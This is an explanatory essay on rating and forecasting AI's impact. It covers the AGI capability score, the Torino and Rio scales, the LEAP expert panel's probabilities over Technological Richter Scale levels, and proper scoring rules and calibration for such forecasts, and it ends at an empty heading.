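*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI capability as a single percentage, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The score gives ten points to each of ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results.

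| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores, so models such as GPT-6 Astra have no official score.

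GPT-5's score of 57% is neither the probability that it is AGI nor the share of jobs it could do, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. The total can't reach 100% until every domain does, so the date depends on the slowest domain and not on the average. The total rose by 30 points in 29 months and would reach 100% in early 2029 at that pace, but three of the ten domains didn't improve at all, and long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

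Critics object to averaging the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, yet such a system could score 90%. The objection affects what scores below 100% mean, but not the definition of AGI, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every domain. Multiplying the domain scores together would expose any zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero overall, despite their real differences.

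### The Torino scale

Astronomers regularly find asteroids that have some small chance of hitting the Earth. NASA's *Torino Scale* page describes how they report the danger with a whole number from 0 to 10 that combines the chance of a collision with its consequences. The International Astronomical Union adopted the scale in 1999. A score of 1 is routine, 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and 8 to 10 are for certain collisions of increasing size. The highest score so far is 4, which the asteroid Apophis held for four days in late 2004.

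The formal rules lose a lot of information when they combine probability and energy. An asteroid carrying the energy of 50 megatons of TNT, about as much as the largest hydrogen bomb ever exploded, scores 3 if its chance of impact is anywhere from 1% to 98%, but 8 at 99%. A 50% chance of an impact like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs scores 7, which is lower than the score for an impact that is certain to happen but would cause only local destruction.

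These oddities rarely matter in practice. Astronomers calculate the probability of impact from the asteroid's orbit and publish it separately, and a few more weeks of observation usually bring the score down to 0. AI forecasters have no comparable observations that would settle their disagreements within weeks.

The wording of a scale's labels also matters. After the press exaggerated the danger from asteroids that scored 1 on the Torino scale, astronomers reworded the scale in 2005 but kept the calculations. The label for a score of 1 changed from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". Richard Binzel, who created the scale, said he hoped the new version would calm fears of "doomsday collisions" (Rayl, 2005).

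### The Rio scale

The Rio scale does a similar job for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Its subject, in the definition given by *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018), is the importance of a *report* of aliens. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed the scale in 2000, and Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, give its formula:

R = Q × δ

Q is how much the discovery would matter if it were real, and δ (delta) is the probability that it is real. R runs from 0 to 10.

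The calculator for the earlier version, Rio 1.1, allowed only five values of δ: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Anyone who thought a signal had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real had to enter either 0 or 0.2. This is probably part of the reason the scale tended to overrate signals, as Forgan and colleagues say it did. The calculator also showed readers only R, not Q or δ.

Rio 2.0 keeps the formula but changes how users work out its parts. Q now depends on how far away the source is, whether communication is possible and whether the senders know about humanity. For δ, users answer questions that produce three scores of up to 10 points each: A for whether the phenomenon is real, B for whether it could be an instrument fault, and C for whether it could be natural or human-made. Then:

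J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

If all three scores are 10, J is 10 and the probability δ is 1 (certainty). Each two-point drop in J divides δ by ten, so J = 8 means 10% and J = 6 means 1%. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying three probabilities because the scores are logarithmic.

*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) applied Rio 2.0 to a real radio signal. With A = 6, B = 8 and C = 1, J fell below its minimum of 0, which made δ 0.00001 and R effectively zero. The astronomers complained that the result was not very informative for signals like this one, because the scale barely distinguishes between cases that score below 1.

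Very different claims can get the same score. A 30% chance of aliens in the Solar System who are talking to us gives R = 10 × 0.3 = 3. Proof of a distant civilisation that we could never contact might give R = 3 × 1 = 3. The official label for a score of 3 is "minor", though the second case would be one of the greatest discoveries in history. Forgan and colleagues recognise the problem and advise scientists to publish Q, J and δ along with R, and to get a second score from an independent team.

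Traphagan (2019), in *Deconstructing the Rio Scale*, argues from a social scientist's perspective that Rio 2.0 is conceptually flawed and that nobody should use it to inform the public. Q does seem to be the weaker part, since nobody has seen how people respond to aliens.

### One AI claim, rated both ways

In an invented example, three people rate the claim that AI will do most paid desk work in rich countries by 2040. Dana thinks it would be a level 9 change on the TRS and gives it a 40% chance. Eli also gives it 40% but thinks it would be only a level 8 change, like electricity. Fay agrees with Dana on the level but gives it only a 4% chance.

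| Person | Pair (level, probability) | Level × probability | Expected impact, if level 8 = 1 and level 9 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | (9, 40%) | 3.6 | 4 |
| Eli | (8, 40%) | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Fay | (9, 4%) | 0.36 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the level by the probability, as the Rio scale does, makes Eli look almost as impressed by the claim as Dana. This is misleading if each TRS level means ten times the impact, because Eli then expects a change one-tenth the size of Dana's, and the step from 9 to 8 barely reflects that difference.

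The last column avoids that mistake by multiplying the probability by the impact itself. Eli and Fay now get the same number, but they disagree with Dana about different things. Dana would have to persuade Eli about what happens to a society once machines do its desk work, but would need to show Fay evidence that AI will be able to do the work and that employers will use it. This difference is obvious from the pairs, which also don't depend on the doubtful assumption that each level is exactly ten times the last.

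A single number is still useful to someone who has to divide money or attention among many possible events. Readers can calculate an event's expected impact from its probability and impact, but they can't recover those two numbers from an expected impact of 0.4. Publishing both numbers is therefore better, since readers can combine them if they need to.

A rating that gives both a level and a probability also needs a date. The Torino score leaves out the time remaining before an impact, so NASA adds it in the written descriptions. For example, a score of 3 deserves officials' attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. Dana gives a level 9 change a 40% chance by 2040, but might give the same change only a 5% chance by 2030.

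## Asking a panel of experts for probabilities over the levels

Dana, Eli and Fay each gave a single level and probability. People who are unsure how large AI's impact will be need to spread 100% over several levels. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to do this in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

### Who is on the panel

The institute sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes where the institute looked for these experts and for two comparison groups.

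| Group | Number | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, employees of well-funded companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI, a standing panel of US economists, people who attend conferences on AI |
| Policy experts | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar bodies |
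| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the company Good Judgment |
| General public | 1,400 | Diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, though others joined because an invited expert recommended them. The panelists may therefore differ from the people who ignored the invitation. Of the panelists, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited.

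Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. The correction roughly doubles the influence of each lab employee on the panel. If those employees are more cautious than colleagues who were too busy to answer, the weighted results still won't reflect those colleagues' views.

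All three groups answer the same questions and see the same background information, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

Murphy and colleagues compare two groups by considering every possible pair of one person from each. When an expert is paired with a member of the public on questions about AI progress, the expert gives the faster forecast about 58% of the time, assuming no ties. The public therefore expects slower progress overall, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Experts and superforecasters are closer still, with no statistically significant difference on 69% of forecasts. Where they differ, superforecasters usually expect less progress.

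The four kinds of expert hardly differed. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic, although groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

### The question about 2040

Respondents gave the probability that AI would be at each level of the TRS by the end of 2040, judged by its "net impact on human society". The descriptions of the levels largely followed Silver's, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. LEAP left out levels 1 to 4, called level 5 the "technology of the month" and level 9 the "technology of the millennium", and listed the Industrial Revolution among the examples for level 9.

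Someone could misread "net" as benefits minus harms and give a low rating to an AI that did enormous good and equally enormous harm. Silver's scale counts both good and bad effects as impact, so that AI would get a very high rating.

Respondents also disagreed about what level AI had already reached. Many who gave high forecasts thought it had reached level 7, and some argued for level 8. Those who gave low forecasts often put it at 5 or 6, and one called it "an extension of the Internet". Two people could therefore expect the same changes by 2040 and still choose different levels.

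The institute told respondents that it would never resolve the question because it is "inherently subjective". LEAP normally offers prizes for accuracy, but here it offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful and informative explanations. These prizes encourage people to think, but respondents face no penalty for exaggerating.

### What the panel answered

The table shows each group's average probabilities.

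| Level by the end of 2040 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 21% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 9 or 10 | 22% | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

In 2026 the superforecasters gave level 9 a 23% chance and level 10 an 8.5% chance, close to the experts' 24% and 11%. In 2025 the superforecasters' estimates had been between those of the experts and the public.

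In their written explanations in 2025, respondents who expected a high level often argued that intelligence is unlike anything earlier technologies provided, and that AI would help improve AI. Those who expected a low level mostly pointed to bottlenecks. One expert gave the example that if world shipping grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now. Similarly, if AI speeds up most of the economy, the parts it can't speed up will hold back the rest.

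The two columns for experts don't cover exactly the same people, so changes in who answered could explain part of the difference. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute also looked at people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. They calculated each person's mean level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

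The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025, with 38%, to level 8 in 2026, with 43%.

These averages hide movement in both directions. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their mean level by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some had presumably changed their minds about AI, while others may have read the descriptions differently the second time or forgotten their earlier answers. Sarma and colleagues hope that questioning the same people repeatedly will help separate real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence. LEAP's TRS question can't show who responds best, because nobody will ever find out which answers were right.

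### What the mean level hides

On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be much more important than electricity and a 30% chance that it will be less important. Their mean of 8.06, which is about the level of electricity, does not show this spread.

The high levels matter more than the mean suggests. If level 8 again counts as 1, level 9 as 10 and level 10 as 100, the experts' 2026 probabilities imply an expected impact of about 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or 13.8 including a small amount for the lower levels. A technology certain to be at the mean level of 8.06 would have an impact of about 1.15, a twelfth of that. About 80% of the expected impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The multiplier of ten is doubtful, but any steep scale would give a similar result.

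The experts' 11% is an average, so it doesn't show how much they agreed. Nine experts who each gave level 10 an 11% chance would average 11%, but so would a panel in which one expert was certain of level 10 and the other eight ruled it out. The median would distinguish the two panels, since it would be 11% for the first and zero for the second. But medians for the separate levels may not add up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues used means.

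For questions about quantities, such as how much electricity AI will use, LEAP's experts give a range as well as a middle estimate. Murphy and colleagues could therefore measure how much of the spread in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty (49%) and how much from disagreement between experts (51%). If the TRS answers are similar, the 11% reflects a good deal of both.

### Scoring a question that has no answer

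One remedy would be for the institute to ask a new group of experts to rate AI on the TRS in December 2040, and score today's forecasts against their ratings. LEAP already plans to settle some of its questions about 2030 this way. For example, respondents predicted what share of the panel will agree in 2030 that making things up is still a serious limitation of AI systems. Researchers use the term "intersubjective resolution" for settling a forecast by other people's judgements.

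Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ezra Karger and others in which similar pooled expert estimates proved accurate in hindsight. But estimates can be checked this way only if the true answer eventually becomes known, and nobody will discover AI's true TRS level. A panel in 2040 might also be so used to AI that it underrates the technology, just as people who have always had electricity may take it for granted. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the panel's attitude as well as AI's impact.

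Another remedy avoids the wait until 2040. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Murphy and colleagues are considering for future surveys, forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. It could work like this for level 10:

1. The institute divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person estimates the other group's median probability for level 10.
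3. The institute compares each estimate with the median that the other group actually gave, and pays more for a smaller error.

If I expect the other group to be careful and well informed, my best guess about its answer is my own best guess about level 10. So each group has a reason to think hard about the real question, even though that question has no answer.

The method works less well for someone who knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer has good private reasons to give level 10 a 40% chance, but expects the other group to say 10%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the group's answer, the engineer expects a penalty of (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for honestly saying 40% and none for saying 10%. The method therefore rewards experts for giving the conventional view, which may be wrong on a subject like AI.

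The third option is to replace the TRS with measured quantities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about growth, productivity, inequality and the share of people in the labour force. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later LEAP survey with a question about financial losses from cybercrime. Researchers can give forecasts like these an ordinary accuracy score.

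Indicators can also show where people disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. A TRS forecast combines both kinds of belief, so an expert who chooses level 7 might doubt that AI will become very capable or think that even very capable AI would change little.

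No indicator means the same thing as a TRS level. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. But they didn't ask the experts how much of the change AI would cause, so the forecast could reflect worries about a recession.

Measurements can also be unreliable. In 2025 LEAP told respondents that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. A later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. LEAP also dropped a question about AI in schools because respondents had understood it in opposite ways.

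### The dispute over three scenarios

LEAP's first survey included a question about AI's abilities at the end of 2030. Respondents read three long scenarios:

- In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load the dishwasher in some modern homes.
- In the moderate one, AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
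- In the rapid one, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months.

The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in December 2030. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14%, and the public gave it 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts.

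The first version of the paper presented the experts' 23% as the probability of rapid progress and used it as evidence that experts were less bullish than the heads of AI companies. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%.

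In Bouchard's other example, people are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Volcanologists will almost all agree, so the percentage will be close to either 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks the chance is 49% might answer 0%.

The same thing can happen with the scenarios. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the respondent expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway, because people interpret the descriptions differently. This respondent has three plausible answers:

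- 10%, the most likely share;
- 26%, the average share, since 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%;
- 20%, if the respondent misreads the question and gives the probability of rapid progress.

LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 26%. Few people would work that out during a long survey.

Working backwards from an answer is no easier. The three invented respondents below all expect an average share of 23%.

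| Respondent | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Hugo | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Iris | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

Only Gita's answer equals Gita's probability of rapid progress, because Gita trusts the whole panel to judge correctly whether it happened. Hugo is sure that rapid progress won't happen but expects nearly a quarter of the panel to say it did. Iris thinks rapid progress is as likely as not but expects most of the panel to say it didn't happen.

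One of the panel's forecasters had quoted the result to Bouchard as a probability. After the criticism, the forecaster admitted the mistake and called it decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. A LEAP team member defended the design as intersubjective resolution, which lets LEAP reward accuracy, and pointed out that LEAP has many other questions. This explains why the institute asked about the panel, but the answers still aren't probabilities.

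By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the paper, which now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected the same mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the project. Bouchard credits the blogger titotal with persuading the institute of the error. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how many respondents answered a different question from the one asked. The error affects one question out of 18, so it has little effect on LEAP's other results.

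Bouchard also objected that the scenarios included no option for less progress than the slow one, which Bouchard considered close to AGI already. The options may have led respondents to think of that much progress as a minimum. The LEAP team member replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Both points could be true, but measuring how much the options influenced the answers would require trying a different set on similar people. AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations show how much wording can matter.

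LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better in that it asked respondents for a probability, but the probability was still about a majority vote of the panel. If the institute had asked about rapid progress in the same way, Gita would have answered 23% and Hugo 0%, which are their real views. Iris would also have answered 0%, despite giving rapid progress a 50% chance, because Iris never expects more than 40% of the panel to admit it. To learn what Iris believes, the institute would also have to ask for Iris's own probability, and accept that it can't score the answer.

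## Scoring forecasts and measuring calibration

Scoring a forecast requires a defined outcome, a deadline and a judge. "Within a year, AI could be writing essentially all code" gives only the deadline. "Essentially all" might mean 90% or 99%, and a claim that something "could" happen is true unless that thing is impossible. Tetlock and Gardner (*Superforecasting*, 2015) write that a forecaster who uses such words "could or might or may be saying almost anything".

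In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that pundits stay vague to keep their credibility in a world that often surprises them.

Even a carefully written forecasting question can go unresolved. A survey about AI progress in 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models for persuasion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category that April, so the question was never answered.

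### What to do with vague claims

A grader can refuse to score vague claims. *Futurist predictions*, Luu's strict review of well-known futurists, excludes John Naisbitt as too vague to score. This is honest, but a vague forecaster then never gets a bad mark. Counting every vague claim as a miss would instead be unfair to forecasters who said only that something "may" happen.

If a forecast is vague only about the outcome, the grader can score it under every reasonable reading. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, written for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction didn't specify how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. Muehlhauser accepts a verdict on an imprecise claim if it is the same under all reasonable readings. Suppose a forecast said AI would write "essentially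 all" code by a deadline. If AI wrote 60% by then, the forecast was wrong on any reading. If it wrote 95%, the verdict depends on the reading, and the grader should publish both verdicts.

Vague probabilities are harder to score. At a workshop described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, people interpreted a "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the speaker's Brier score is 0.09 if "likely" meant 30% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. Speakers may also remember having meant whichever number looks better in hindsight.

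Lehner and colleagues therefore take the decision away from the speaker:

1. They list every event that a document forecasts, in its own words.
2. Several readers each write down the probability they think the document conveys, whatever they believe themselves, and the researchers average the answers.
3. Other people, who haven't seen the document, judge whether each event happened.
4. The researchers score the averages like any other probabilities.

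In one test, readers estimated the probabilities implied by 237 forecasts in 14 documents about world politics, including two US intelligence estimates, and judges decided whether the predicted events had happened. One estimate called Turkey "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. The two judges disagreed about whether it had, so the forecast was not scored. Most forecasts were easier to judge, and when both judges gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Allowing for the judges' mistakes barely changed the results.

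Lehner and colleagues compared old documents with ones that people had read before the events, and found no sign that knowing the outcome biased the probabilities readers inferred.

### The logarithmic score and proper scoring rules

The obvious way to score a forecast, by the probability it gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, saying 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The true chance is one in six. Someone who honestly says 17% scores about 0.72 on average, but someone who says 5% scores 0.80, and 0% would score higher still.

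A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their real belief. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score:

log score = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so higher scores are better there. For the die, an honest forecast of 1/6 scores 0.45 on average under this rule, and a forecast of 5% scores 0.54.

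The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gave 99% to an event that didn't happen gets a log score of 4.6, and someone who gave 99.9% gets 6.9. Had the event happened, the bolder forecast would have scored only 0.009 better. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. The worst possible Brier score is 1. An infinite penalty is arguably fair to someone who claims certainty, but it also lets one typing error ruin a forecaster's whole record. Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

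### The ranked probability score

A forecast over the levels of the TRS has several possible outcomes in a fixed order. The log score ignores the order, because it uses only the probability of the level that occurred. The ranked probability score does use it. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability of a given level or anything lower:

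RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²] / 3

This is the version for four outcomes. F₁ is the forecast probability of level 7 or below, F₂ of level 8 or below and F₃ of level 9 or below. Each O is 1 if the corresponding statement turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are again better.

Suppose that judges rate AI on the TRS in 2040 and then score three earlier forecasts. The panel's forecast is the 2026 average of LEAP's experts, and the other two are invented.

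| Forecast | 7 or below | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Optimist | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The panel's cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.89. If the judges choose level 8, the true values are 0, 1 and 1, so the panel scores (0.30² + 0.35² + 0.11²) / 3 = 0.075. If they choose level 10, the true values are all 0 and the panel scores (0.30² + 0.65² + 0.89²) / 3 = 0.435.

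| Forecast | RPS if level 8 | RPS if level 10 | Log score if level 8 | Log score if level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.075 | 0.435 | 1.05 | 2.21 |
| Sceptic | 0.214 | 0.841 | 1.90 | 4.61 |
| Optimist | 0.298 | 0.098 | 1.90 | 0.69 |

If the outcome is level 10, the log score and the RPS both rank the optimist first and the sceptic last. If it is level 8, the panel wins easily under both rules. The sceptic and the optimist tie for second on the log score because both gave level 8 a 15% chance. The sceptic has the better RPS because the sceptic's 80% was only one level out, while half of the optimist's probability was two levels out. A four-outcome Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for the separate levels, favours the optimist by 1.07 to 1.36 (lower is better) because the sceptic put 80% on a single wrong level.

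All three rules are proper, so properness can't be the basis for choosing among them. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) points out that proper scores often rank imperfect forecasts differently. Whoever runs the contest should therefore pick the rule before the outcome is known.

The sceptic also benefits from the grouping of the lower levels. Suppose the sceptic's 80% was all on level 5 and the optimist's 5% all on level 7. If the judges scored levels 5 to 10 separately and chose level 8, the sceptic's RPS would be 0.38 and the optimist's 0.18, which would reverse their ranking. The RPS also treats all steps as equal, as *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) notes, although a step on the TRS supposedly means ten times the impact.

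Wheatcroft thinks that the order of the outcomes shouldn't count. In simulations with football results, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the RPS or the Brier score. That is a good reason to prefer it when there are hundreds of matches. But a TRS forecast has only one outcome, and the judges could easily rate it one level too high or too low. The RPS seems safer here because a small error by the judges changes it less.

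Wheatcroft also warns that the better forecast can get the worse score on a single outcome, whichever rule the judges use. If a home win really has a 90% chance, then "90%" is a better forecast than "100%", even though "100%" will score better nine times out of ten. If AI reaches level 10, the optimist will have the best score of the three, but that wouldn't show that the optimist's forecast was the best, because an outcome with an 11% chance sometimes happens.

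### Calibration curves and the parts of the Brier score

With many forecasts, a grader can draw a calibration curve by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and plotting the share of events in each group that happened against that probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Of the 51 events that Lehner and colleagues' readers put at about 90%, 41 happened, or 80%. That point is below the diagonal, so the documents' forecasts were somewhat overconfident at that level.

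The Brier score mixes calibration with other things. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

In each group, let p be the stated probability and q the share of events that happened, and let b be the share that happened overall. Then:

- reliability is the average of (p − q)², weighted by the size of the groups, and measures miscalibration, so a *low* value is good;
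- resolution is the weighted average of (q − b)², and measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones;
- uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

"Resolution" in this formula does not mean settling a question. Here is the split for Ada, Ben and Cleo, the three invented forecasters with ten forecasts each.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
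|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (calibrated) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Ben (overconfident) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Cleo (expected too much) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Cleo's Brier score is better than Ben's, but only because Cleo had easier questions. Just two of Cleo's ten milestones were reached, and a set of questions has less uncertainty when most of them resolve the same way. Cleo and Ben have equal reliability scores.

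Squaring removes the direction of an error, so the reliability figure doesn't distinguish Ben's overconfidence from Cleo's directional bias. A calibration curve shows the difference, because Ben's points are below the diagonal at 90% and above it at 10%, while Cleo's only point is below it.

A useful forecaster has more resolution than reliability error. Ada meets this standard but Ben doesn't, and he would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

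Published predictions rarely allow such a full analysis, because people choose what to predict in public. Most of the forecasts that Lehner and colleagues scored gave an event a 70% to 90% chance. Obvious forecasts were missing, and there were few forecasts of unlikely events. With such a narrow spread of probabilities, even a perfectly calibrated author will have poor resolution and a fairly bad Brier score. This selection affects calibration much less, so calibration is a fairer test of people who mostly announce what they expect to happen.

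### Ranges

When forecasts are ranges of dates or amounts, the equivalent of calibration is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Coverage for 80% ranges should be about 80%, and a lower figure means the ranges are too narrow.

Forecasters can easily fake good coverage. Someone asked for ten 80% ranges could give eight that run from now to the year 3000 and two absurd ones, and get exactly 80%. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a method by Roger Cooke that scores people on both their calibration and how informative their ranges are.

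Ranges can also be scored with a proper scoring rule. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the range missed, and lower is better. If an event happens in 2038, someone who said 2028 to 2036 scores 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. Someone who said 2026 to 2046 scores 20, and someone who said 2032 to 2040 scores 8.

### How little ten forecasts show

Suppose two people each give ten separate milestones an 80% chance. One is calibrated, while the other is so overconfident that only 60% of the events they call 80% likely happen. The chance that exactly k of the ten milestones happen is C(10, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(10 − k), where r is the true rate (0.8 for the first person and 0.6 for the second) and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k milestones from ten.

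| Milestones that arrive | Chance if the true rate is 80% | Chance if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |
| 7 | 20% | 21% |
| 8 | 30% | 12% |
| 9 or 10 | 38% | 5% |

If seven milestones arrive, a reader learns almost nothing about which forecaster is calibrated, because both had about the same chance of that result. A calibrated forecaster should expect eight, but that result is only two and a half times as probable for the calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one. A reader who began by thinking either was equally likely to be the calibrated one should end up about 71% sure of having found the right one. With a hundred milestones, the reader could conclude that the forecaster is calibrated if more than 70 arrive and overconfident otherwise, and would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case.

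Smaller differences take even longer to detect. A comment on *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a hypothetical case in which every event has a 45% chance. One forecaster always predicts 45% and the other 55%. The worse forecaster still has a 24% chance of looking better after 51 questions, and an 8% chance after 201.

Tournament organisers therefore use a lot of questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, ranked people on more than 100 questions over about nine months. Skill does persist, since forecasters' scores on two random halves of the project's questions had a correlation of 0.75. But rankings from one season to the next had a correlation of only about 0.4, so a single season's rankings depend a good deal on luck.

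The questions also have to be comparable. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) shows that forecasts become more accurate as the resolution date approaches, so a person who answers late will look more skilled than one who answers early. Comparing people who answered the same question at the same time helps to avoid this.

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. Epoch AI suggests that scores on several AI benchmarks rise together because they reflect one underlying "capability" factor. A single new model may beat expectations in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week. A forecaster who made one guess, that progress would be fast, then appears to have been right three times.

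If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more benchmarks never brings the total to two. Metaculus gives less weight to closely related questions in its tournaments, which prevents double counting but adds no information. A better test would include questions about outcomes with different causes, such as company revenue, new laws and employment.

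### Grading before the deadline

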